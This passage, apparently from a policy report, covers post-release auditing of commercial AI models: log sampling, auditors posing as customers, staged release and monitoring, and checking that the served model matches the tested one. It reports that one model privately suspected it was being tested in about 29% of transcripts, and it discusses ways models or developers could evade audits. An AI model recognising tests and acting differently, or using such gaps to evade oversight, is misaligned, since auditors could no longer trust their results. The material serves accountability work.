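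Outside auditors also depend on the developer for the conversations, which its privacy promises may prevent it from sharing. Tamarisk could select a flattering sample of real conversations. Its auditor should therefore set the sampling rule, choose the period to sample only after that period has ended, and have the calculation run on Tamarisk's servers under supervision. This makes tampering harder, but the auditor still has to trust that the logs are complete.

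### Checks after release

An auditor can also act as a customer. Suppose Tamarisk's auditor writes 1,000 new prompts and splits them at random. It sends half through the official testing channel and half through ordinary paid accounts, over several weeks that Tamarisk doesn't know in advance. If the model fails on 8% of the first half and 12% of the second, the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant. This could mean that the testing channel has stricter filters or a different model. The comparison would not detect a model that recognises the auditor's style, since both sets of prompts share that style.

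Tamarisk may close an account that sends many harmful requests. The closure interrupts the test, but it also shows that the safeguards worked, so the auditor should record it as part of the result. Before the test, a small group at Tamarisk that doesn't run the monitoring must give the auditor written permission to break the ordinary terms of use. Spreading the prompts over many accounts makes the auditor harder to spot, but the test then no longer shows how Tamarisk handles one persistent attacker.

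Later checks are necessary in any case because the product keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend a new review after each major release or serious incident, and continuous automatic checks of how the model behaves through its public interface. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should rest mainly on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation rather than on tests before release. It reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts.

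A check after release finds a fault only once customers have met it. Staged release limits the harm by giving the model to a few thousand people first, but a single user is enough for some harms. Monitoring also depends on being able to see what a model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the UK institute had expected. Live monitoring is therefore a poor reason to drop pre-release tests.

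### Confirming that the tested model is the one on sale

This check is easy for a model that anyone can download. The auditor computes a short digital fingerprint of the files it tested, and anyone can compare it with the fingerprint of the released files. Changing even one number in the model changes the fingerprint.

Most commercial models run on the developer's servers, and customers see only the answers. An auditor can still compare the tested model with the public service by sending both the same ordinary prompts many times and comparing the spread of answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used this method to compare 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the versions Meta had released. Eleven services gave statistically different answers. The companies may not have cheated, since compressing a model to save money can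 also change its answers.

The comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the tested model, so the developer has to keep one running or place it with a third party. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because changes to the hidden instructions, the filters or the software that runs the model also alter the answers, though those changes may still matter to safety. When the answers differ, the auditor should run a fresh sample of the safety test on the public service before deciding whether the old result still applies. Matching answers to ordinary prompts are less conclusive than matching fingerprints, because a service could send harmful requests to a different model from the one that handles ordinary ones. The comparison should therefore include some of the kinds of request that the audit covered.
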